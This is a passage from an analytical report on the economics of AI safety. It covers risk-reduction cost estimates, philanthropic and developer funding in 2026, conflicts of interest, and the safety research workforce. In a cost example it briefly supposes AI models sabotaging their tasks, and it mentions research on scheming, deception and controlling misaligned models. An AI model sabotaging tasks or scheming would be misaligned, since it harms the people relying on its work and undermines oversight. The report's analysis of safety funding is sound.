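All of these results come from scenarios. The 75% risk is again the AI Futures Project's figure, and Gan uses 25% as a lower alternative. Gan sets the effectiveness of safety research to match a judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This implies that a year of safety research at 5% of compute removes about 64% of all later danger. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, so nearly tripling the share of compute used for safety speeds up learning by only 36%.

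### How much risk a dollar removes

The dollar estimates can be compared by the cost they imply for lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The table includes the range Sempere calculated from the field's past costs.

| Estimate | Cost of removing 0.01 points of risk |
| --- | --- |
| Sempere, low end | $1.8 million |
| Sempere, high end | $1.25 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, if the package removes 0.5 points | $8 billion |
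| Shulman and Thornley, if it removes 0.1 points | $40 billion |
| Jones, baseline | $1.2 trillion |

The highest figure is more than 600,000 times the lowest. If each of 340 million lives is valued at $10 million, removing 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk is worth $340 billion. By that measure, every row except Jones's would justify spending. The figures are not strictly comparable because Shulman and Thornley's package is mostly for pandemics.

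Sempere's range comes closest to a measurement, but it depends on his guess at how much risk the field had removed. Shulman and Thornley rely on their own judgment, and Jones chose a wide range of values for his simulations.

Asteroid defence is easier to test than AI safety research. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Safety researchers can measure whether a technique reduces failures in today's models, and the synthesis of research on AI agents described earlier found that safety training reduces them. But estimating how much this lowers catastrophic risk requires further assumptions.

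Suppose a $50 million project halves the rate at which AI models sabotage their tasks, and such sabotage accounts for a tenth of a 1% extinction risk. If the technique worked equally well on future systems, it would reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of working on them, the expected reduction is 0.00005 percentage points, which is still worth $1.7 billion to Americans. A funder can therefore be very pessimistic about a project and still find it worthwhile. But almost any project would pass this test, including useless ones, and the calculation ignores the possibility that a project makes AI more dangerous by speeding up capabilities.

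The next table uses the simple model from the start but counts only American lives. It shows the best total spending, not a yearly amount. As before, k is the amount of money that removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

| Extinction risk | k = $1 billion | k = $1 trillion | k = $42 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $5.8 billion | zero | zero |
| 0.38% | $9.5 billion | $2.6 trillion | zero |
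| 5% | $12 billion | $5.1 trillion | $59 trillion |

If safety is cheap, someone who thinks the risk is 5% would spend only about twice as much as someone who thinks it is 0.01%, but if safety is expensive, the first would spend trillions and the second nothing. Better evidence about how expensive safety is (k) could therefore change the right budget more than further argument about the probability of extinction.

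### If the danger is negligible or the research does not work

Some estimates of the risk are very low. Growiec and Prettner list 0.38% from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, and less than 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The economist Joshua Gans attended the conference where Jones's paper was discussed, and wrote an essay called *i think we will be ok* in response to the many people there who thought a superintelligent AI might well kill everyone.

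Growiec and Prettner overstate what follows from LeCun's estimate when they argue that even it would justify spending at least 10% of consumption. In their illustration of his view, the two 1% chances of extinction apply only if AI takes over, which they give a 0.5% chance. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, accounting for this reduces the justified spending from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%. That is still a lot of money, and spending it would be justified only if it removed the whole risk.

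Other sceptics accept the danger but doubt that research will reduce it. Growiec and Prettner note that some researchers think current machine-learning methods can never make the most powerful kind of AI reliably aligned, and would rather work on systems whose safety they can prove mathematically. On that view, the right amount to spend on aligning AI built with current methods could be close to zero even if the risk were 50%.

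Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to choose safety spending separately from the speed of development. Someone who believes AI is dangerous and safety research is ineffective has a strong reason to want the most powerful systems delayed or never built. With θ at 1.5, the government in Growiec and Prettner's model would refuse to build these systems unless the immediate risk was below 0.28%.

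Delay can only partly replace safety research, though. In Gan's model, slowing capability research helps mainly by giving safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means society spends longer with dangerous models. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, a small slowdown would by itself make a catastrophe more likely.

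## Who pays for safety research, and how much

Philanthropists expect to give roughly $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than half of which will come from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Government grant programmes are much smaller. AI developers may spend more on safety than all philanthropists combined, but only Anthropic appears to have published a figure that would help estimate this spending.

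### From $9 million to more than $1 billion

Sebastian Farquhar estimated that the AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. Much of the growth in spending since then has come from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

A second large funder, the Future Fund, appeared in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed it, and it committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes in its first few months. FTX collapsed that November, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. Charities that had counted on the fund's grants never received them, and some had to return money they already had, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

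Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone, and it expects its 2026 total to pass $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving has two main reasons for hurrying. The head of its AI safety grantmaking thinks AI could transform society within a few years, partly because AI companies' revenues are growing fast and AI agents now do much of the coding. Coefficient also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio reasoned similarly that if a lot of money is about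 to reach the charities he supports, his own donations will do more good before it arrives.

Coefficient will promise the $1 billion in 2026, but its grantees will spend some of it later. For example, its funding for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, is more than $70 million over two years. Its funding for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years.

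The $168 million also covers a broad category of work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million, or about 7% of that total. The percentage is rough because the two figures come from different counts, but alignment research in the narrow sense clearly received much less than $168 million. That changed substantially in July 2026, when Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

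### The other philanthropic funders

The figures in the table come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, last updated on 1 November. Many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | zero | $250 million |
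| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools European and other donors' money | unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026 | zero | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
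| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here than the $351 million it reports itself because Manifund counted everything in two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

Some money appears in the table twice. BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, makes grants but also receives them from Coefficient. Lightcone Commons distributes money from several other funders. But even if every dollar from those two also appeared in another row, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by only 3%.

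A bigger problem is that several of the 2026 figures are targets. Longview's $200 million comes from a job advertisement that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. Astralis had raised a little over $60 million by August. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising about $130 million of grants in June, but had not published a list of them by November.

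A more cautious estimate is about $1.5 billion, with only that $130 million counted for the OpenAI Foundation, $60 million for Astralis, and last year's amounts for Longview and Macroscopic. Expected money sometimes fails to arrive. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had followed through.

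Much of the total pays for things other than research. Astralis, for instance, focuses on governance and international cooperation, and Coefficient's fieldbuilding grants pay for courses, events and career advice.

### Government grants

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million and now has £27 million (about $36 million), according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, about one in 13. The projects include economists' work on rules and incentives for AI systems and physicists' work on making training more predictable.

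Some of this money comes from outside government. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, just over a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities also contributed. UK AISI planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but in *The Alignment Project* it says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

In 2024, another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced a £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which pays universities to study interpretability, control and robustness. Manifund puts AI Forge's latest awards at about $1.5 million each for one year, so 24 of them would cost about as much as the Alignment Project.

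Some governments also employ safety researchers directly, for example at UK AISI, and grant totals leave out their pay. Including it would raise the figure for government spending, but that money is not available to academics seeking grants.

### What developers spend on their own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published the best available figure for a developer. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, and safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

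Anthropic considers the 6% figure for safety's share of research compute conservative, because it counted all compute that served safety and capability equally toward capability. If, for example, another 10% of research compute served both purposes, splitting it evenly would raise safety's share to 11%.

One week may also be unrepresentative. If a large training run used half of the compute that week and then ended, the same amount of safety work would make up 12% of the remaining compute use the next week.

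Compute figures also leave out researchers' work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A developer could give safety 6% of its compute but a much larger share of its researchers' time, in which case the compute share would understate its effort.

Even so, the sums could be large. If a developer spent $10 billion on research compute, a 6% share for safety would be $600 million. If several developers together spent $25 billion and each gave safety 6%, their spending on safety compute alone would be $1.5 billion, equal to the cautious estimate of this year's philanthropic total.

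Gan's model of how a developer should divide its compute assumes that safety research gets a tenth as much as capability research. If everything outside Anthropic's 6% was capability research, safety got about one-sixteenth as much at Anthropic.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but gives no amount. In July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new alignment team over four years. It broke up the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised compute. No other large developer appears to publish a share comparable to Anthropic's.

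Developers' gifts to outside researchers are easier to count and much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million in 2023. The fund has distributed most of its money, and Manifund thinks it is winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers compute for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which it valued at $250 million over five years. That is $50 million a year if spread evenly, though supplying its own compute presumably costs Nvidia less.

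In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it wants other developers to publish similar measurements and plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own. Without outside monitoring, a developer could improve its reported share by relabelling projects.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard method in which each company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which model and for how many hours of chip time, and publish totals by category. They warn that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, the error could be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

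Auditors would still need to decide what counts as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research. They want a definition that could limit capability work, and a looser one would let companies avoid the limit by renaming projects. Their approach makes sense for setting a limit, but using it to measure safety budgets will understate them.

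### Why data centres are the wrong comparison

Comparing safety grants with the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend on data centres, as writers often do, exaggerates the gap. A data centre lasts for years, while most grants pay for one to three years of work. Much of a data centre's computing power also serves customers instead of research, and most of the world's AI chips do not belong to the leading developers' research programmes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

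In a hypothetical example, companies spend $500 billion on data centres that last five years, or $100 billion per year of use. If the leading developers use half of the capacity, and half of that goes to research, their research compute costs $25 billion a year.

| Comparison | Capability dollars per safety dollar |
| --- | --- |
| $500 billion of construction against $1.5 billion of philanthropy | 333 |
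| $25 billion of research compute against $1.5 billion of philanthropy | 17 |
| $23.5 billion of capability compute against philanthropy plus $1.5 billion of developers' safety compute | 8 |

The last row still leaves out developers' staff. Since capability teams are probably much bigger, including everyone's pay could widen the gap again.

Anthropic's compute shares avoid most of these problems because they measure both kinds of research in the same company, week and unit. By that measure, Anthropic used about $16 of other research compute for every $1 of safety compute. Epoch AI points out that developers' share of the world's chips may rise a lot within a few years. Data-centre spending would then be a somewhat better guide to capability research.

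### How much AI wealth could add

Safety research could soon receive far more money from people who became rich through AI. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the company's November flotation price, according to the Associated Press. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the publication Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion.

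In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) stresses that the founders could still change their minds about the pledge. She also notes that the size of all Anthropic's planned giving depends on the company's share price.

Employees have also made pledges, and Anthropic matches their donations with its own shares. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer staff. About half of the staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

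Anthropic has also created a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares. Sultan and Shah describe the fund in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* as a company that Anthropic would own outright. The board could add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time Anthropic's value rose by half. The fund may give money to charities or directly to groups of people, or help workers affected by AI, but it may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

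The OpenAI Foundation, the other very large philanthropy, controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, valued the planned stake at more than $100 billion.

The next table separates what these donors have promised from what they must give or have already paid out.

| Source | Size | How firm it is | Set aside for safety research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
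| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Promise they can withdraw | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion | Pledges, valued by TechCrunch | Employees choose the causes |
| Anthropic's matching | About $53 billion | Obligations to match past pledges, with over 550 million shares in reserve | Follows employees' choices |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | In a fund that Anthropic controls | Nothing specified |
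| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Over $100 billion | Already the Foundation's property | Part of about $130 million in grants |

Donors have actually paid out far less. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had committed $815 million across all its programmes and disbursed nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund. The $130 million in the table is for "AI resilience", which includes making models safer, but also preparing for biological and cyber attacks and studying AI's effects on young people. The Foundation's first $50 million grant programme was for AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity.

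Similarly, Anthropic's earliest large commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects jobs, which is useful research but does not directly help prevent a catastrophe.

Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, KSL reports. Some will then give them to donor-advised funds, which let donors give now and choose the recipients later. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to give away their whole fortunes, though he expects AI's dangers and potential benefits to make this group give with more urgency.

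The Anthropic money may be somewhat more focused on safety than most philanthropy. UA.News cites interviews suggesting that much of it will go to safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where each dollar does the most good. But effective altruists also support charities that fight malaria, poverty and animal cruelty, several of which are preparing for a share of the money.

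At the flotation price, the Anthropic rows of the table total roughly $250 billion, assuming the employees' pledges don't include the founders' promises. If donors gave away 5% of that each year and a tenth of their gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.25 billion a year, a little more than Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If only a hundredth went to safety, the field would receive $125 million. If a disaster or a market crash cut Anthropic's share price by 80%, these sums would also fall by 80%, perhaps just as people became more worried about AI.

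FTX is a warning, but Anthropic differs from it because Anthropic's shares get their value from the real products it sells. Kaufman therefore expects charities to be able to keep what they receive, even if the whole industry later collapses.

### The risks of relying on one funder

Coefficient provides between 54% and 67% of this year's philanthropic money, depending on which total one uses. If it cut its budget by a quarter, the field would lose more money than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the five smaller funders expect to give combined.

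Its main donor, Moskovitz, is also personally funding $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he contributes to Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is funding the rest of that round and is the largest named donor to Lightcone Commons. Someone who applies to all three funders may therefore be asking the same two people for money.

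Concentrated funding has helped the field to grow quickly. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving can pay for an entire new institute. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for one that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It has also simplified its approvals, partly because a shortage of staff time was holding back its grants. A typical grant now needs active agreement from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

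A mistaken idea about which research matters could shape much of the field. A small funder can correct the mistake only if it has money and different views. The Long-Term Future Fund, one long-standing alternative, used to give $5 million to $6 million a year. It gave only about $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its successor expects to give $4 million this year.

Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a funder they depend on. Direct evidence is scarce because self-censorship is hard to observe, but funders do pay attention to what applicants say in public. In October, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to public statements the recipient had made. The organisation that runs its grant process also says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread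 calls for violence. Many funders would refuse to support calls for violence, but deciding what would inflame debate takes much more judgment.

### When AI wealth pays for scrutiny of AI companies

Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review developers' safety claims and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But according to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has written that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

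Suppose an employee keeps $10 million of Anthropic shares and gives another $1 million of shares to a nonprofit that tests AI models. If the nonprofit publishes a finding that cuts the share price by 5%, the employee loses $500,000. The nonprofit loses nothing directly if it has already sold its shares, but its staff may worry that the employee will give less next year.

Critics expect AI companies' staff to favour groups whose work does not threaten the industry. Karnofsky argues for helping companies reduce more risks without slowing them down, an argument critics see as motivated reasoning. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence for her claim, since funders turn down most groups for ordinary reasons. Transformer, which reported the accusation,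 gets most of its money from Coefficient.

Tallinn's giving is evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that donors who profit from AI won't pay for work that could reduce their profits. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among the priorities he funds. But he is only one donor, so his example is weak evidence of how the thousands of employees who may soon become donors will give.

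Coefficient has tried to remove its own financial interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved that stake into an undisclosed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to KSL. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that, by default, neither it nor the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, will keep a stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. The shares will instead go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

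This largely removes one conflict of interest, because if Coefficient pays for policy work that makes an AI company more valuable, the malaria charity will benefit instead of Coefficient. Giving away the shares does less about conflicts that come from friendships, marriages and ties to former colleagues. The words "by default" also allow exceptions.

Astralis goes further and refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. The rule protects its independence, but if the whole field adopted it, safety groups would have to turn down most of the new money they are preparing for.

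The Alignment Project instead accepts companies' money but keeps them out of its decisions. OpenAI says its $7.5 million increased the number of projects that could be funded without influencing how UK AISI chose them. Experts had reviewed many of the proposals before the money arrived, which makes the claim easier to believe. Future rounds are less protected from influence, because a programme that gets a fifth of its money from one developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

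## The safety research workforce and its labour market

Most safety funding pays for people's time, so its results depend on whom organisations can hire. By one count, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. Far more people apply to join the field than it can take, yet many senior jobs stay empty for months.

### Counting the staff

That figure comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count two half-time staff as one) did technical safety research and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He listed every organisation he could find and used its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people worked on safety.

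The curve he fitted to his data shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, or doubling every 3.6 years. That rate is probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had its current staff from the day it opened. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010. Comparing his two totals gives growth of 40% a year, which is probably too high, because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

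The 2025 total is probably too low as well. One commenter noticed that McAleese keeps revising his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true number was 50% to 100% higher. McAleese counted only 90 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, because he left out staff who work on safety part of the time. He also missed many university researchers who study safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. He made a smaller error in the other direction by counting 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where one researcher thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from the most advanced AI.

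Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. Growth of 21% would bring the technical total to about 730. Some organisations are growing much faster. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, according to Coefficient Giving, and Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months. But these groups are not typical, because funders chose them for expansion.

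Another commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the capability workforce grows by 30% to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% and safety staff by 21%, the number of capability researchers per safety researcher will double in about six years.

### Counting the papers

Conference papers identify many safety researchers who are missing from staff lists. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts.

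| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

About 85% of this growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety field, meaning those with no link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available full text in 2026.

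About a third of the 2,328 papers are about making models resist attacks, finding ways to break them, or building safeguards, work that often has commercial value. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about controlling models that might be misaligned. These numbers are low partly because researchers on those topics often publish in workshops, preprints and blog posts, which the count excludes, along with anything developers keep private.

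A paper count is also a poor measure of effort, since one paper may take two months and another two years. Because the model classified papers by title and abstract alone, authors who describe ordinary work as safety research could have inflated the total.

### What should happen when researchers are scarce

In a normal labour market, employers who cannot find enough workers raise pay, which attracts people from other jobs and encourages students to train. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the workforce grows when pay rises by 1%. Suppose funders increase total spending on pay by 50%. If the elasticity is 2, the field gets 31% more researchers and pay rises by 14%. If it is 0.5, the field gets only 14% more researchers and pay rises by 31%.

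The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the US government's research spending went into higher pay for scientists, because their number changes slowly. He concluded that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high.

Higher pay would also change how much society should spend. If it doubled the cost of reducing risk, k in the worked example would rise from $1 billion to $2 billion. The best budget would rise from $4.6 billion to $7.8 billion, and twice as much risk would remain. This calculation somewhat overstates the cost to society, because part of the extra money makes researchers richer.

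Some people will accept less money for work they care about. In a 2004 study, Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that companies that let scientists publish their research paid about 25% less. A similar discount would help safety charities hire more researchers on the same budget. But as they grow, they will have to hire people who care less about the mission and expect pay closer to the market rate.

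Training new safety researchers is slow. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who starts one now may finish after the period that many safety funders worry about most. Fellowships take only months, but they cannot prepare a beginner to run a research team.

A field can also train more researchers than it can later fund. The US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, and universities hired and trained more biomedical researchers. When the budget stopped growing, more people were competing for grants, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Something similar could happen in AI safety if gifts from AI shareholders grow quickly and then stop.

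Safety organisations may also train too few people because those they train can leave. Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that an employer has little reason to pay for general skills that a worker can take to a competitor. A charity that spends a year teaching someone to run experiments on language models may then lose them to an AI developer. This is a good reason for philanthropists to pay for training directly.

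### What the jobs pay

Advertised pay varies widely. The table includes MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, and Anthropic's fellowship for people entering the field.

| Position | Advertised pay |
| --- | --- |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI (2025) | $555,000 a year plus shares |
| Engineer, Survival and Flourishing Corp | $250,000 to $350,000 a year |
| Anthropic Fellow | $3,850 a week |
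| Technical staff, UK AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 a year (about $87,000 to $193,000) |
| AI fellow in residence, Schmidt Sciences | $160,000 a year |
| Fellow, MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month plus housing and meals |
| New US postdoctoral researcher, National Institutes of Health scale | about $62,000 a year |

These jobs are too different to show how much pay a given person gives up by choosing a charity or a university. For instance, the OpenAI job was a senior post, and the Survival and Flourishing Corp engineers build grant-making software.

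Salary comparisons also omit shares, which make up the largest difference in pay and which charities cannot offer. The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge roughly tripled between early 2026 and November, when the company went public. An employee who received $300,000 of shares at the earlier price would have had about $900,000 on paper by then.

Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to pay more so that they can compete for the best people. Some of the extra pay will go to staff who would have worked there anyway, but it may also keep people who would otherwise have left for an AI developer.

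### Many applicants and few supervisors

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers and 108 people accepted, according to its *Stream–applicant matching*. Many other research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Even so, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably complete safety research fellowships in 2026. At McAleese's growth rate, existing organisations would add only about 125 technical jobs in a year. If his count and his growth rate were both half the true figures, these organisations would add about 500. Some fellows attend more than one programme, and others go back to university, join developers or start something new, but safety organisations still have far too few jobs for all of them.

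People who get into the best-known programmes seem to do well. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Anthropic has said that 40% of its first group of fellows later joined the company full-time. Neither figure measures how much the programme helped, because people who can win such competitive places might have found safety jobs anyway. MATS could estimate its effect by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. In 2026 it used scores to choose about 600 people for the final stage, so it already has much of the data it would need.

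There are few openings for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had a senior title. Eight organisations is a small sample, and many jobs never get advertised.

The main limit on hiring junior safety researchers appears to be a shortage of people to supervise them. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust.

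Suppose a junior researcher produces half as much as a senior one. If supervising the junior takes 30% of a senior researcher's time, the organisation gains the equivalent of 20% of a senior researcher's output. If it takes 60%, the organisation gets less done than before. Employers find it hard to tell from a CV how much supervision a junior will need, so rejecting both kinds of candidate can be safer.

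Finding people to mentor for a few weeks seems to be easier than finding people to supervise an employee for several years, which is a much bigger commitment. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 57 mentors, chosen from 115 applicants, for 98 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. Good research managers don't have to be great researchers, so project managers and executive coaches from other fields could do the job with some knowledge of AI safety.

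Experienced people from outside the field struggle to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who immediately looked qualified. Yet positions stay open for months, and one candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

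Of the 25 interviewees, 18 were trying to enter the field, and most had responded to an earlier article on the subject, so frustrated applicants were probably overrepresented. The number of applications can also overstate the number of capable candidates. One recruiter met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their CVs, and some people with impressive backgrounds did poorly in work trials.

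Still, employers seem to cause some of the shortage themselves, because some would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. That makes sense if a bad hire could do lasting damage, but it is harder to defend for an organisation that expects AI to transform the world within a few years.

### Are people or money scarcer?

Coefficient Giving says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and it is also short of staff. But a funder with a billion dollars to give away will notice a shortage of people more readily than a shortage of money.

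By contrast, grantmaking.ai, a small grant programme, funded 33 of 581 applications in the summer of 2026, giving $1 million in total, or about $30,000 each on average. Its reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91, according to Manifund. If all 33 winners were among the 91, another 58 projects had a reviewer's support but got nothing. Funding those projects at the same average size would have cost less than $1.8 million, or under 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

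An endorsement does not prove that a project was worth funding, and the reviewers presumably put the strongest ones first. But the field could easily have afforded all 58. It may have lacked grantmakers with the time to review them. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If this year's funding totals $1.5 billion, a cautious estimate, each is responsible for an average of $25 million to $50 million. Checking a $30,000 proposal can take nearly as long as checking one for $3 million, so a busy grantmaker will tend to choose the larger one.

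Some funders have found ways around this. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November, averaging about $7,200. It also reports that BlueDot takes about five days to decide on its smallest grants. In September, Coefficient transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot.

Experienced AI safety researchers, managers and grantmakers are scarce, and money attracts them only slowly. Beginners are plentiful but lack paid, supervised positions. More money would help beginners only if some of it paid for supervision.

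The effect of hiring also depends on where new staff come from. If a charity hires a safety researcher from a developer, the total number of safety researchers stays the same unless the developer replaces them. If it hires a capability researcher, one person moves from capability work to safety work. Coefficient's Project Tailwind could draw on either group. It offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and Coefficient thinks many good candidates now work at the leading developers.

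### The 2026 resignations

Several researchers resigned publicly from AI developers in 2026, for different reasons. In February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the same week, writing that it was hard to make sure the organisation's principles really guided its actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

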